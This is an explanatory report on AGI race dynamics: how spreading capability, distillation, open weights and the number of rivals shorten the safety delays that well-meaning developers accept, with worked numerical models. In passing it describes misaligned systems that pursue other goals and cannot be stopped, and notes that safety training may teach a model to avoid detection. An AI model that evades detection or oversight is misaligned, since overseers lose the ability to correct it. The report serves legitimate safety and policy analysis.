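# How Competition Among Well-Intentioned AGI Developers Shortens the Delay They Accept for Safety

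## The argument and its terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Several companies are trying to build one. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for "pacing the frontier", which means deliberately developing AI more slowly than one could so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon backed the idea. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), opens with this episode and the main obstacle to slowing down, that each firm may expect a rival to press ahead if it does.

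More rivals make the obstacle larger, or so a common argument goes. The argument is about developers who mean well, and it has four links:

1. A developer delays a powerful system in order to make it safer.
2. While it waits, other organisations learn to build something as powerful.
3. Each new arrival gives every careful developer more reason to fear that someone less careful will deploy first, so each accepts a shorter delay.
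4. Developers deploy their systems with less safety work done and more risk of catastrophe remaining.

These links form a loop because the rivals can reason the same way. If one developer decides to wait three months instead of the twelve it had planned, every other developer that expects this has less time and may cut its own wait in turn. But a short delay also gives others less time to catch up, so delays need not shrink to zero. How far they shrink depends largely on how fast capability spreads compared with how fast safety work reduces the risk.

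A capable developer is an organisation that could soon build a system as powerful as the one under discussion. Its lead is how far ahead of the next developer it is, measured in time. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system reliably pursues what its developers and users intend. The catastrophe in the argument is usually a failure of alignment, in which a powerful system pursues something else and its developers cannot stop it.

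### Delay, threshold and hurdle

There are three ways to describe how patient a developer is. The acceptable delay is the longest postponement a developer will accept for safety. The deployment threshold is the remaining risk of catastrophe at which it stops waiting and deploys. The hurdle is the reduction in risk it requires before accepting one more month of delay. These are easy to mix up because when a developer becomes more hurried, its acceptable delay goes down but its threshold or hurdle goes up.

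In an invented example, a finished system carries a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if its developer deploys it today, and each month of safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk. The first month cuts the risk by one percentage point, the second by 0.9 points, and each later month by a little less than the one before.

| | Patient developer | Hurried developer |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment threshold | 5 percent | 8 percent |
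| Hurdle | 0.5 points a month | 0.8 points a month |
| Acceptable delay | 7 months | 3 months |

Here the threshold and the hurdle lead to the same delay. After seven months the risk is down to 4.8 percent, which meets the 5 percent threshold, and an eighth month would cut it by slightly less than half a point, which falls short of the hurdle. The delays differ when safety work is slow. If a month removes only a fiftieth of the remaining risk, a developer that insists on 5 percent has to wait almost three years, while a developer with a hurdle of half a point deploys at once, since even the first month would cut the risk by only 0.2 points.

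Formal models tend to express risk as a hazard, the chance per unit of time that an event happens given that it has not happened yet. The event can be a catastrophe or a rival's deployment. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) gives the example of a hazard of 1 percent a month, which adds up to 0.12 over a year, or about an 11 percent probability of catastrophe. Gan states the hurdle in cumulative hazard, which for small risks is nearly the same as percentage points of probability. "The value of a month" is the hazard that one more month of delay would remove. A lab accepts the month if its value is at least as high as the lab's hurdle.

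### Why safety takes time

Delaying a model's release improves safety only if people use the time to reduce the risk. A developer that finishes a model, does nothing for a year and then releases it has lost a year and made nobody safer. Most ways of reducing the risk are slow.

Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, describes what a careful company might do in the months before anyone else could deploy a comparable system. It could train the system on unusual and adversarial situations, look for security holes that a misaligned system might exploit, study the system's internal states, and keep testing whether these measures work. But if developers penalise only the bad behaviour they can see, and trust the system once that behaviour stops, they may train it to avoid detection. A clean test result is therefore weak evidence that the system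 is safe, and after a bad one the developer has to do more research, fix the system and test it again.

AI systems can do some of this work, perhaps eventually most of it. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, thinks this helps a great deal but that how much time those systems have still matters. The systems also need chips. In Gan's model, a lab divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger models and safety research, so computing power used for one is unavailable to the others.

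In the same model, a year of safety research at the usual level of effort multiplies the hazard at every later level of capability by about 0.36. Gan fitted that figure to a scenario, so it is illustrative rather than measured. Waiting also adds risk, because a dangerous system already in use remains dangerous for as long as it stays in use. If safety research taught labs nothing, waiting would only add risk, and in the model labs would not slow down even if they could all agree to. The argument about acceptable delay therefore assumes that safety work succeeds at some reasonable rate.

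The timing of the delay may also matter. Stronger models can make safety research more productive, and knowledge gained later loses less value because less development follows it. For these reasons, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) rejects the assumption that pausing early to learn is always best.

Some delays come after a model is finished. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against this kind of delay unless the developer also holds back further development and its own internal use of the model. When the post appeared, Anthropic had kept its model Claude Mythos from public release for four months and still had not released it. A company that withholds a model from customers while its staff use it to build the next one has delayed much less than the release date suggests.

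### What "well-intentioned" means

In this report, a developer is well-intentioned if it both wants a good outcome for the world and believes that the risk of catastrophe is real.

Carlsmith describes an actor who does not think alignment risks are real. This actor rushes ahead whatever anyone else does, and would not want a general slowdown even if one were possible. Such a developer would probably deploy early even without rivals, so competition explains little of its behavior. It matters to the loop because careful developers are afraid of it.

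The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model have a different motive. They care only about profit, so a disaster matters to them only because it would end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also counted the harm to society would find it easier to hold back. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, similarly describes two teams that hope to gain wealth or power from their systems. Both teams could understand the alignment problem perfectly and still be tempted to move resources out of safety to win.

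Even without greed, concern about safety can itself pressure developers to hurry. Karnofsky imagines a leading company, "Magma", whose own system might cause a catastrophe (the "action risk"). If Magma refrains from deploying it, a less careful company may deploy something at least as dangerous (the "inaction risk"). A sequel, *Nearcast based deployment problem analysis*, assumes that Magma is a good actor. According to a footnote, even such a company might deploy a system with a real chance of causing a global catastrophe, on the reasoning that others would otherwise deploy systems more likely to cause one. The footnote adds that the bar for doing this should be high, because any developer may be biased toward thinking that the world is better off if it acts first.

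This reasoning depends on developers believing that the risk is serious but that disaster is not certain. Grace (2022, *Let's think about slowing down AI*) points out that someone who regards powerful misaligned AI as near-certain death gains nothing by building it before a rival does. The pressure falls on developers who think their own system would probably turn out well, or at least better than the alternative.

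The real companies may not fit this description. The summary of 80,000 Hours' interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025 after Karnofsky had joined Anthropic, begins with the point that "The AI race is NOT a coordination problem". If most developers would keep racing even with a firm assurance that the others would slow down, then the loop describes only a few careful companies, and most of the industry's speed has other causes.

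### Where the argument comes from

No single early work seems to set out all four links. For some years, people discussed the spread of capability and the incentives of racing developers as if they were separate problems.

The racing half of the argument was formalized first. As early as 2013, Armstrong and colleagues modeled teams that skimp on safety to finish first. Dewey (2015), in *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff*, added that if each of many projects carries some risk, humanity's chance of survival decays exponentially until something ends the period of risk. Dewey also expected that many projects might be unable or unwilling to invest enough in control, which is roughly what a careful developer fears about its rivals.

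The other half of the argument is about who can build the technology. Bergal, writing for the research group AI Impacts, described scenarios in which a very large number of people can build unsafe AGI before anyone can build safe AGI. Bergal drew on the state of machine learning at the time, when small teams soon reproduced large organisations' results with far fewer resources, researchers had strong norms of openness, and large organisations did not seem able to keep software secret from a determined thief. Bergal had the impression that others paid more attention to bad incentives among a small number of actors, such as arms races, which fits the idea that the two halves developed separately.

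*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) considers developers that halt because their models have become too dangerous or too hard to align, and finds that a growing number of other organisations could continue. In Gan's model, more rivals make labs less patient because each additional lab raises every lab's hurdle, provided that the industry's total hazard at a given pace stays the same however many labs there are. The labs in that model compete for a commercial prize, so the result does not transfer directly to developers whose only concern is the world's safety.

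### Where the loop can break

The argument needs every link to hold, and there are at least three places where one might not.

Capability may fail to spread, or may spread too slowly to matter. Bergal's reasons for expecting fast diffusion depended on conditions in a particular field at a particular time, and companies can change some of those conditions by publishing less and guarding their systems better. Other channels are harder to close. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, so a company that sells access to its model also lets competitors learn from it to some extent. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and its release cannot be undone. If a developer does keep a long lead, it can do what Carlsmith calls "burning a lead", which is to slow down alone and spend the time on safety without falling behind. The size of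 the lead limits how long it can do this, and Karnofsky's Magma has a lead of somewhere between six months and two years.

The loop would also break if every lab published its capability findings immediately and in full, because no lab could then get ahead. In Gan's model, the labs would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. This is a limiting case, since real publication is late and partial, and it reaches foreign rivals whom the model leaves out. It still suggests that the problem is partial spread, which puts rivals close behind the leader but leaves the leader a prize worth racing for.

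Developers may also trust one another. Race models partly represent this through enmity, which is how much worse a team finds a rival's success than its own. A developer with little enmity toward a careful rival loses little if that rival finishes first. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model competition between states and find that when the two sides are only moderately adversarial, the one behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Carlsmith argues that going slowly can be an equilibrium, meaning that no participant gains by changing its own choice alone. Rushing can also be an equilibrium in the same situation, so the outcome may depend heavily on what each side expects. Liability and customers' demand for reliable products can also encourage caution, so *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) does not conclude that competition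 always reduces safety.

Finally, a common rule may limit every developer's speed or deployment. A developer can then wait without losing its place to a rival, because its rivals must wait too. Carlsmith is fairly pessimistic about such rules even within one country, where a government can enforce them, and even more pessimistic about rules between countries, where no comparable enforcer exists. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* suggests that a halt might require global coordination and strict oversight of computing power, and that even these would probably not give full control over who builds what.

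## How capability spreads while a developer waits

A developer that waits gives its rivals time, and some of its safety work may also give them useful information. It can partly control this information by publishing and selling less, but it cannot control the price of chips or what other laboratories discover.

### Cheaper computing and better algorithms

Training a large model takes an enormous amount of computing power, or compute, but the cost of reaching any fixed level of performance keeps falling. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, by Pilz, Heim and Brown, attributes this to hardware that delivers more computation per dollar and algorithms that need less computation for the same result. In 2017, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000. By 2021 it cost $5. OpenAI's language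 model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic reported matching its performance for a tenth of the price. At these rates, the cost halved about every six months for the ImageNet classifier and about every seven months for GPT-3's level of performance.

This channel depends only on the passage of time, because prices fall for everyone whether or not the waiting developer does any safety work or reveals anything about it.

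Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish two effects of the falling cost of training. The access effect is that more organisations can afford to train a model of a given capability. The performance effect is that each organisation gets a more capable model for the same money, so the biggest spenders reach new capabilities first.

These effects influence the loop differently depending on what the leader does with its time. Suppose a model's ability depends on training spending multiplied by compute efficiency, and efficiency doubles every *h* months. If the leader spends *R* times as much as a rival, the rival reaches the leader's present level after *h* × log₂*R* months. If efficiency doubles every six months, a rival with a quarter of the leader's budget needs 12 months, and one with a tenth needs about 20.

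If the leader keeps training new models, capability still spreads, but the rival with a quarter of the budget stays 12 months behind indefinitely. The leader can also use its better system against the dangers this spread creates, for example to find and fix security holes before someone careless exploits them with a weaker model. Pilz, Heim and Brown warn that this will not work everywhere, because in some fields attack may be much easier than defence. For example, even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for a poison that a somewhat weaker model helped to design.

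A leader that pauses gains nothing from the performance effect, and its rival catches up after 12 months and then moves ahead. Something similar happens when a technology reaches what Pilz, Heim and Brown call a performance ceiling, where extra compute hardly makes a model more useful and followers narrow the gap, but a pause limits only the leader.

A leader can therefore stop for roughly the length of its lead. This is only approximate, partly because budgets change. In the example, a rival that doubles its spending arrives six months sooner. But the simple model also leaves out two advantages of the largest developers, which have raised their spending faster than everyone else and keep some of their better algorithms to themselves. A leader that delays only its releases while training stronger models in private holds its position but does not lower the risk from its internal systems.

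### Staff and theft

Researchers take their knowledge with them when they change jobs. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), counts the movement of staff and interns as an important way ideas spread. Someone who leaves without any documents still knows which approaches worked and which failed. More people will leave during a long delay than a short one, whatever its purpose. A delay might also drive out researchers who are impatient to see people use their work.

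The chance that someone steals a model also grows the longer its developer waits. If thieves had a hypothetical 2 percent chance each month of stealing the model's parameters, the chance would be about 11 percent over six months and 38 percent over two years. Some of the risk comes from insiders. In 2024, US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with copying hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centers while secretly working with companies in China.

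Safety work can add to this exposure because the staff and outside testers who examine a system need access to it. But theft and job changes would continue during any kind of delay.

### Publication and the option to pause

Publication spreads ideas only when a developer chooses to publish. Bostrom uses "openness" mostly to mean releasing all relevant source code as promptly as practicable and writing freely about algorithms and insights. Even then, copying an idea takes time and effort, so whoever had it first keeps a short advantage. But if everyone has the same algorithms, and perhaps the same code, developers differ mainly in computing power and data. More organisations can then work close to the frontier, and the leader is less far ahead.

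A developer's lead matters because safety work can take time. Bostrom imagines a control method that takes six months to design, build and test after the rest of the system works. Developers may be unable to start earlier if the method depends on details of the finished system. A team with a one-year lead can do this work and stay ahead, but a team with a two-month lead that waits six months may lose its place, and its influence over what happens next, to someone less careful.

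Safety can also reduce performance. A safe system might run a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. Only a developer with a long enough lead could accept this temporarily while it looked for a better method or arranged international coordination to keep faster, more dangerous systems from being launched. As the lead shrinks, the developer can use fewer safety methods, until winning may be incompatible with "any safety method that incurs a delay or limits performance".

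Bostrom adds that with enough competitors, at least one team will probably be willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards, and that more competitors will find it harder to agree on restraint. Gan finds that complete and instant sharing removes the race. This does not really contradict Bostrom, because the developers he describes can still get ahead through computing power, data or a final insight they keep private.

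Other kinds of sharing worry Bostrom much less:

- **Safety techniques and risk analysis.** Sharing these seems "unambiguously good", as long as it does not reveal too much about other things.
- **Values, goals and governance.** Openness here is generally welcome. A developer that expects to benefit from a rival's success has less reason to sacrifice safety to beat it.
- **Capabilities and forecasts.** The effects are mixed, since this information helps governments and the public to prepare but may also intensify the race.
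- **Early science and code.** Sharing these may do little harm if dangerous systems are still far off, because the ideas would have spread by then anyway.

The last of these suggests that a developer could start open and close up later. One of the main attractions of openness is that it might commit developers to sharing the benefits of advanced AI, but Bostrom notes that a policy doesn't commit a developer if the developer can reverse it at the critical moment.

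When Bostrom wrote, Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences. Leading companies now disclose much less about how they build their best models, so publication probably accounts for less of the spread of capability than it did then.

### Products, distillation and open weights

A product can help competitors even if its maker publishes nothing about how it works, because it shows them what is possible and therefore where to spend their money. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems in long chains of written reasoning. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts it 130 days behind the first proprietary model to reach the same score. OpenAI had released o1-preview, a reasoning model whose full reasoning it hid from users, 130 days before R1. The short interval is consistent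 with demonstrations helping competitors a lot, but we can't tell from it how much was due to the demonstration and how much to other channels.

Distillation requires access to the stronger model, so outsiders can't distill a new system that a company keeps entirely to itself. They can still distill the older models it sells during the delay. Distillation probably helps a rival match the model it copies more than surpass it, so rivals should be able to use it to catch up with the leader's last public release more easily than with an unreleased system.

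An open-weight release gives everyone the whole model at once. The British government's AI Security Institute, which tests how dangerous such models are, points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that users can also remove a released model's safeguards. In a controlled test described by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It derived the attacks from security fixes that had not yet reached users. A careful developer can withhold its own weights, but other organisations go on releasing theirs while it waits.

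### A safety technique that improved the product

Safety research can itself advance capability. The best-known case is a method OpenAI used to make GPT-3 follow instructions. GPT-3 had learned to predict text from the internet rather than do what users asked, and it often ignored requests or made things up. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) treated this as an alignment problem.

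The researchers hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good answers and trained the model to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same request. The researchers used these rankings to train a second model to predict which answers people would prefer, and used its predictions as the reward while training the first model further.

The result, InstructGPT, was more truthful than GPT-3 and much more useful. Human evaluators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For the largest model, the main version of the extra training took less than 2 percent of the compute used for GPT-3's original training. OpenAI published the method and used a similar one for ChatGPT, and other companies adopted it widely.

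People's preferences reflect more than ability. The method mostly made GPT-3's existing abilities easier to use, and performance on some standard tests fell until the researchers adjusted the training. Still, a competitor that read the paper learned how to build a better product. The safety technique was itself the improvement, so publishing it caused the kind of spillover that Bostrom's condition on sharing safety techniques is meant to exclude.

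Some safety work, such as testing a model for deception or protecting its parameters from thieves, helps a rival much less in building a stronger model. Competition discourages safety work that brings no commercial benefit, but it has little effect on techniques that improve the product, because even a hurried developer wants them.

### How far behind the followers are

Researchers usually measure a gap by finding the date when a leading model first reached the follower's score. Raschka does this for open-weight models with an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The research group Epoch AI uses its own Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models, using results from 16 benchmarks and 35 models. UK AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report and *Open-weight AI models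 are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) give separate estimates for cybersecurity.

| Source | Date or period (2026) | Follower | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December 3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model | 93 days |
| Raschka | December 3 | Amazon Ergo, the best US open-weight model | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | January to May | Best open-weight model on each day | 4 months on average |
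| CAISI | April | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| UK AISI | July | GLM-5.2, on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry | October | GLM-5.3, on cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |

Apart from Amazon Ergo, the models named in the table are Chinese. The lag grows each day that no better open-weight model is released. When the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, the model was 64 days behind, and by December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days. Epoch AI smooths out these changes by averaging the gap over every day of the period.

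The choice of tests makes a bigger difference. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about two months behind the frontier, while CAISI estimated eight months. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of difficult science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, an unpublished programming test, they scored 44 and 78. *How far behind are open models* finds the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Epoch AI considers it plausible that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to public tests.

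CAISI combines its test results using a statistical model from educational testing. Each AI model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability of success is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. On the scale that CAISI reports, an extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, so a gap of eight months can mean about 12 times the odds.

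The measured gap also depends on how catching up is defined. Epoch AI recalculates its index many times from random resamples of the test results, and counts an open-weight model as level with an earlier leader if it comes out ahead in at least 5 percent of the resamples. Under a stricter rule, which required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher than the leader's, the average gap would be six months instead of four.

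The gap shows no clear sign of closing. Epoch AI found that it averaged three months from January 2023 to October 2025, slightly less than in early 2026. On cyber tasks, UK AISI found that the gap had narrowed from an earlier 6 to 10 months, and its later test of Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that the gap has stayed about the same since July. In that test, the model matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, on three new simulated networks.

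Single releases can give a more dramatic impression. Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, beat the leading American models in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding when it was released in July, and Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But a joint government evaluation, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found that the model was significantly below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks.

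All these figures compare publicly available models. Raschka and Epoch AI both point out that leading companies may have stronger models they haven't released, so the real lead could be longer. The private lead matters most to a company deciding how long to wait.

The leading American companies are closer to one another than to the open-weight developers. In October, *The Epoch Brief* reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 166 points on Epoch's index, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). If one of these companies stopped alone, another would overtake it before an open-weight developer did. The three-to-eight-month gap to the open-weight developers is a better guide to how long the whole leading group could wait together. Even that gap is about as long as the six months of control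 work in Bostrom's example.

### How much distillation explains

In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models to build competing ones.

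People disagree about whether distillation is legitimate and how much it matters. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July. Reuters cites an unnamed US official who said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

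How long a developer can wait depends partly on which explanation is right. If Chinese companies keep up mainly through distillation, a company that withholds its new system also withholds much of what they need to match it, and it might be able to wait longer than the measured gaps suggest. If they owe their progress mostly to their own research, withholding the system will slow them much less. The measured gaps fit either explanation, and claims from unnamed officials and industry insiders are weak evidence of how much each contributes. It seems safe to say that distillation helps Chinese developers, but the evidence that they would stall without it is much weaker.

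### The computing gap

A developer that knows how to build a model still needs the machines to train it. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Epoch AI (2026) gives a November estimate that one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia, has only about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient.

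A rival that lacks chips cannot get them from a published paper or a departing engineer. Pilz, Heim and Brown note that compute also determines how many copies of a trained model a developer can run, so a rival with an equally good model may still be unable to deploy it on the same scale.

Yet the computing gap looks larger than the capability gap. If a Chinese developer had 7 percent of an American rival's training budget, and efficiency doubled every six months, the earlier formula would put it almost two years behind, but the measured lag is three to eight months.

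This comparison is crude, because one data center does not represent a country, American companies use much of their compute to serve customers, and algorithms for today's language models may be improving faster than the older figures imply. Even so, it suggests that Chinese developers are gaining knowledge through distillation, publications or good research of their own with limited means. Limited computing power is a barrier, but it has not kept them years behind.

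### What slows the spread, and what it costs

Secrecy works best against small rivals. Bostrom illustrates this with a model that he admits is too simple to be realistic. In the model, a system needs three key ideas, and a lone researcher has a 10 percent chance of finding each one in a given period, or a one in a thousand chance of finding all three. Ten researchers who share their work with each other have about a 65 percent chance of finding each idea and a 28 percent chance of finding all three, which makes them more than 270 times as likely to succeed. If everyone publishes, the lone researcher may need only the last idea, and the team is only about 6.5 times as likely to find it. By the same logic, secrecy does little against another large laboratory, which can find the missing ideas for itself.

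Secrecy also has drawbacks. Bergal and Bostrom both expect a secretive organisation to have more trouble recruiting, since researchers like to publish to build their reputations. The organisation also loses outside criticism. Bostrom suspects that developers fool themselves more easily about safety than about capability, because capability gets more objective feedback. If so, safety is where they most need that criticism. Letting selected outsiders examine the system would preserve some of it, but a few more people could then leak something.

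Security helps protect a model from theft, but it doesn't stop a rival from making the same discovery independently. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), a RAND study, describes 38 ways an attacker might steal a model's parameters and recommends keeping them on fewer systems and giving fewer people access. These restrictions make daily research slower and less convenient, including safety research.

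Developers can also keep their weights private and give outside researchers supervised access, as Pilz, Heim and Brown recommend. This mainly hurts users who want to run or adapt a model on their own machines, including some who are defending against attacks. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the AI company Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article calls this overstated, because attackers can change their methods in a week, faster than a hospital can. Limiting how much customers can query a model makes distillation harder, but it also reduces the developer's sales and hinders honest users.

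Concentrated computing power may be the hardest barrier to copy, and it gives the most power to whoever already has the machines. Bostrom expects a race decided by hardware to favour existing wealth and governments. Some people may prefer that to control by whichever small group makes a lucky discovery. A few large data centers are easier to oversee than thousands of small ones, but this advantage shrinks as training needs less computing power. If efficiency doubles every six months, a data center that is 16 times too small to train a particular model today will be large enough in two years.

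## Why good intentions do not remove the pressure to deploy

If a leading developer stops for a year, several rivals will probably be able to build a similar system before the year is over. That can hurry even a developer that wants only to avoid a catastrophe and would happily let someone else have the money and the credit. How much it should hurry depends on how fast its own system becomes safer, how many rivals it has, and how dangerous it thinks their systems are.

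### A developer that cares only about catastrophe

The following example is invented, and its numbers are not estimates of any real risk. A developer has finished a powerful system. If it deploys now, the probability of catastrophe is *p*, and safety work reduces *p* at a rate *s* per month. It has *m* rivals, each with a finished system that carries risk *q*. Each rival deploys with hazard *h* per month. The first system deployed settles the outcome. It either causes a catastrophe or works well enough to protect the world from all the others. The developer wants to minimize the probability of catastrophe and does not care who deploys first.

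One more month of waiting reduces the developer's own risk by about *s·p*. But there is also a chance of about *m·h* that a rival deploys during that month, and then the world faces a risk of *q* instead of *p*. So the developer should wait only while

s·p > m·h·(q − p)

The two sides are equal at the deployment threshold:

p* = m·h·q / (s + m·h)

Let *s* be 0.05, *h* 0.01 and *q* 0.4, and let the developer's own risk also start at 0.4, so that its system is at first no safer than its rivals'. Its risk then falls by about 5 percent a month while theirs stays the same. The developer delays until its risk reaches the threshold p*, which takes ln(0.4/p*)/s months.

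| Rivals | Deployment threshold | Delay | Chance that a rival deploys first | Overall risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7% | 36 months | 30% | 17% |
| 3 | 15% | 20 months | 44% | 26% |
| 6 | 22% | 12 months | 52% | 31% |
| 10 | 27% | 8 months | 56% | 34% |

The developer's motives are the same in every row of the table. With ten rivals, it delays deployment by 8 months instead of the 36 it would have taken with one, and it deploys at four times the risk.

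Hurrying is also the right choice for this developer, given what it believes. If it waited 36 months while facing ten rivals, a rival would almost certainly deploy first, and the overall risk would be 39 percent, compared with 34 percent if it hurried. If all eleven developers did the same safety work and waited 36 months, the first deployment would carry a risk of only 6.7 percent, but no single developer can bring that about by waiting.

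With no rivals, the threshold is zero and the developer never deploys, because in this example it gains nothing from a working system. Real developers do see a downside to waiting. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) mentions that his father died of a disease a few years before a cure arrived. Counting benefits such as earlier cures would shorten every delay in the table, but competition would not be the cause of that part of the reduction.

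The number of rivals can also grow during the delay. Suppose it rises steadily from one, at a rate of one every six months. The threshold rises as the developer's own risk falls, and the two are equal after about 17 months, at a risk of about 17 percent. (If the rivals arrive in whole steps, at months 6, 12 and 18, the developer deploys when the fourth rival appears, at a risk of 16 percent.) With a single permanent rival, the developer would have waited 36 months, so the spread of capability shortens its delay by about half.

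Still, a rival that will become capable next year is no reason for the developer to deploy today, because the rule is to compare this month's gain in safety with this month's danger from rivals.

### How much depends on distrust

The pressure in this example comes entirely from the gap between *q* and *p*. Suppose the developer believes instead that its rivals' systems are exactly as safe as its own at every date. Then *q* equals *p*, the right-hand side of the rule is zero, and the developer loses nothing by waiting. If a rival deploys next month, the world faces the same risk as if the developer had deployed that day. The rival might still deploy too early and cause a catastrophe, but the developer could not have reduced that risk by deploying first, so it keeps waiting however many rivals it has.

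A little distrust may not be enough to stop the developer from waiting. If it thinks its rivals' systems are always *k* times as dangerous as its own, then *p* cancels out of the rule and it waits as long as *s* is greater than *m·h*·(*k* − 1). With the same numbers as before, it would still wait if it had one rival whose system it thought was up to six times as dangerous as its own. The limit falls to about 2.7 times with three rivals, 1.8 with six, and 1.5 with ten. Having more rivals therefore reduces the distrust needed to create pressure to deploy, but does not create that pressure by itself.

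This makes the estimate of *q* very important, and developers have little to base it on. In the original example, where *q* is fixed, the threshold is proportional to *q*, so halving the estimate of the rivals' risk halves the threshold and adds about 14 months to the delay, however many rivals there are. Going from three rivals to ten shortens the delay by about 12 months, so a twofold error in estimating the rivals' risk can change the delay more than seven extra rivals do.

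A developer's mistakes about its own system matter just as much. If a developer with three rivals believes its system is half as dangerous as it is, it deploys after about six months, thinking the risk is 15 percent when it is actually 30 percent.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat's story shows how someone with good motives can get *q* wrong. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how Rotblat noticed in 1939 that splitting uranium released more neutrons than it took to start the process, so a chain reaction and an enormous explosion were possible. He vowed to tell nobody, but changed his mind when war broke out because the Germans were probably working on a bomb. He confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat, so he left the Manhattan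 Project.

Distrust in this sense is a belief about how careful a rival is. It differs from the enmity in race models because a developer could be glad to see a rival succeed and still expect it to fail.

### The unilateralist's curse

Developers can distrust one another without thinking that anyone is greedy or reckless. Suppose several of them have built similar systems, all unsafe, and each will deploy only if it judges its own system safe. They are equally careful and equally well-meaning, but judging safety is hard, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of getting it wrong. The chance that at least one of *N* developers wrongly deploys is 1 − 0.9^*N*:

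| Developers | Chance that at least one errs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 6 | 47% |
| 10 | 65% |

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. It arises when any one member of a group can take a step that affects everyone, and each member decides on its own judgment. In their model, a step has a true value *V*, which is negative if the step is harmful. Each agent sees *V* plus a random error and acts if the result is positive. If *V* is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a single agent acts wrongly about 16 percent of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one acts wrongly is about 50 percent.

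The agents in the model are unselfish, and each is as likely to underestimate the value as to overestimate it. But the group acts on its highest estimate. As the group grows, the highest of many independent estimates tends to get further above the truth, even though their average tends to get closer to it. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse, in which the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's worth.

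The rival that deploys first is therefore likely to be one that has judged its own system too favorably. This limits the reassuring result above. A developer might believe that its rivals are, on average, as careful as it is, and still expect the systems they deploy to be more dangerous than average.

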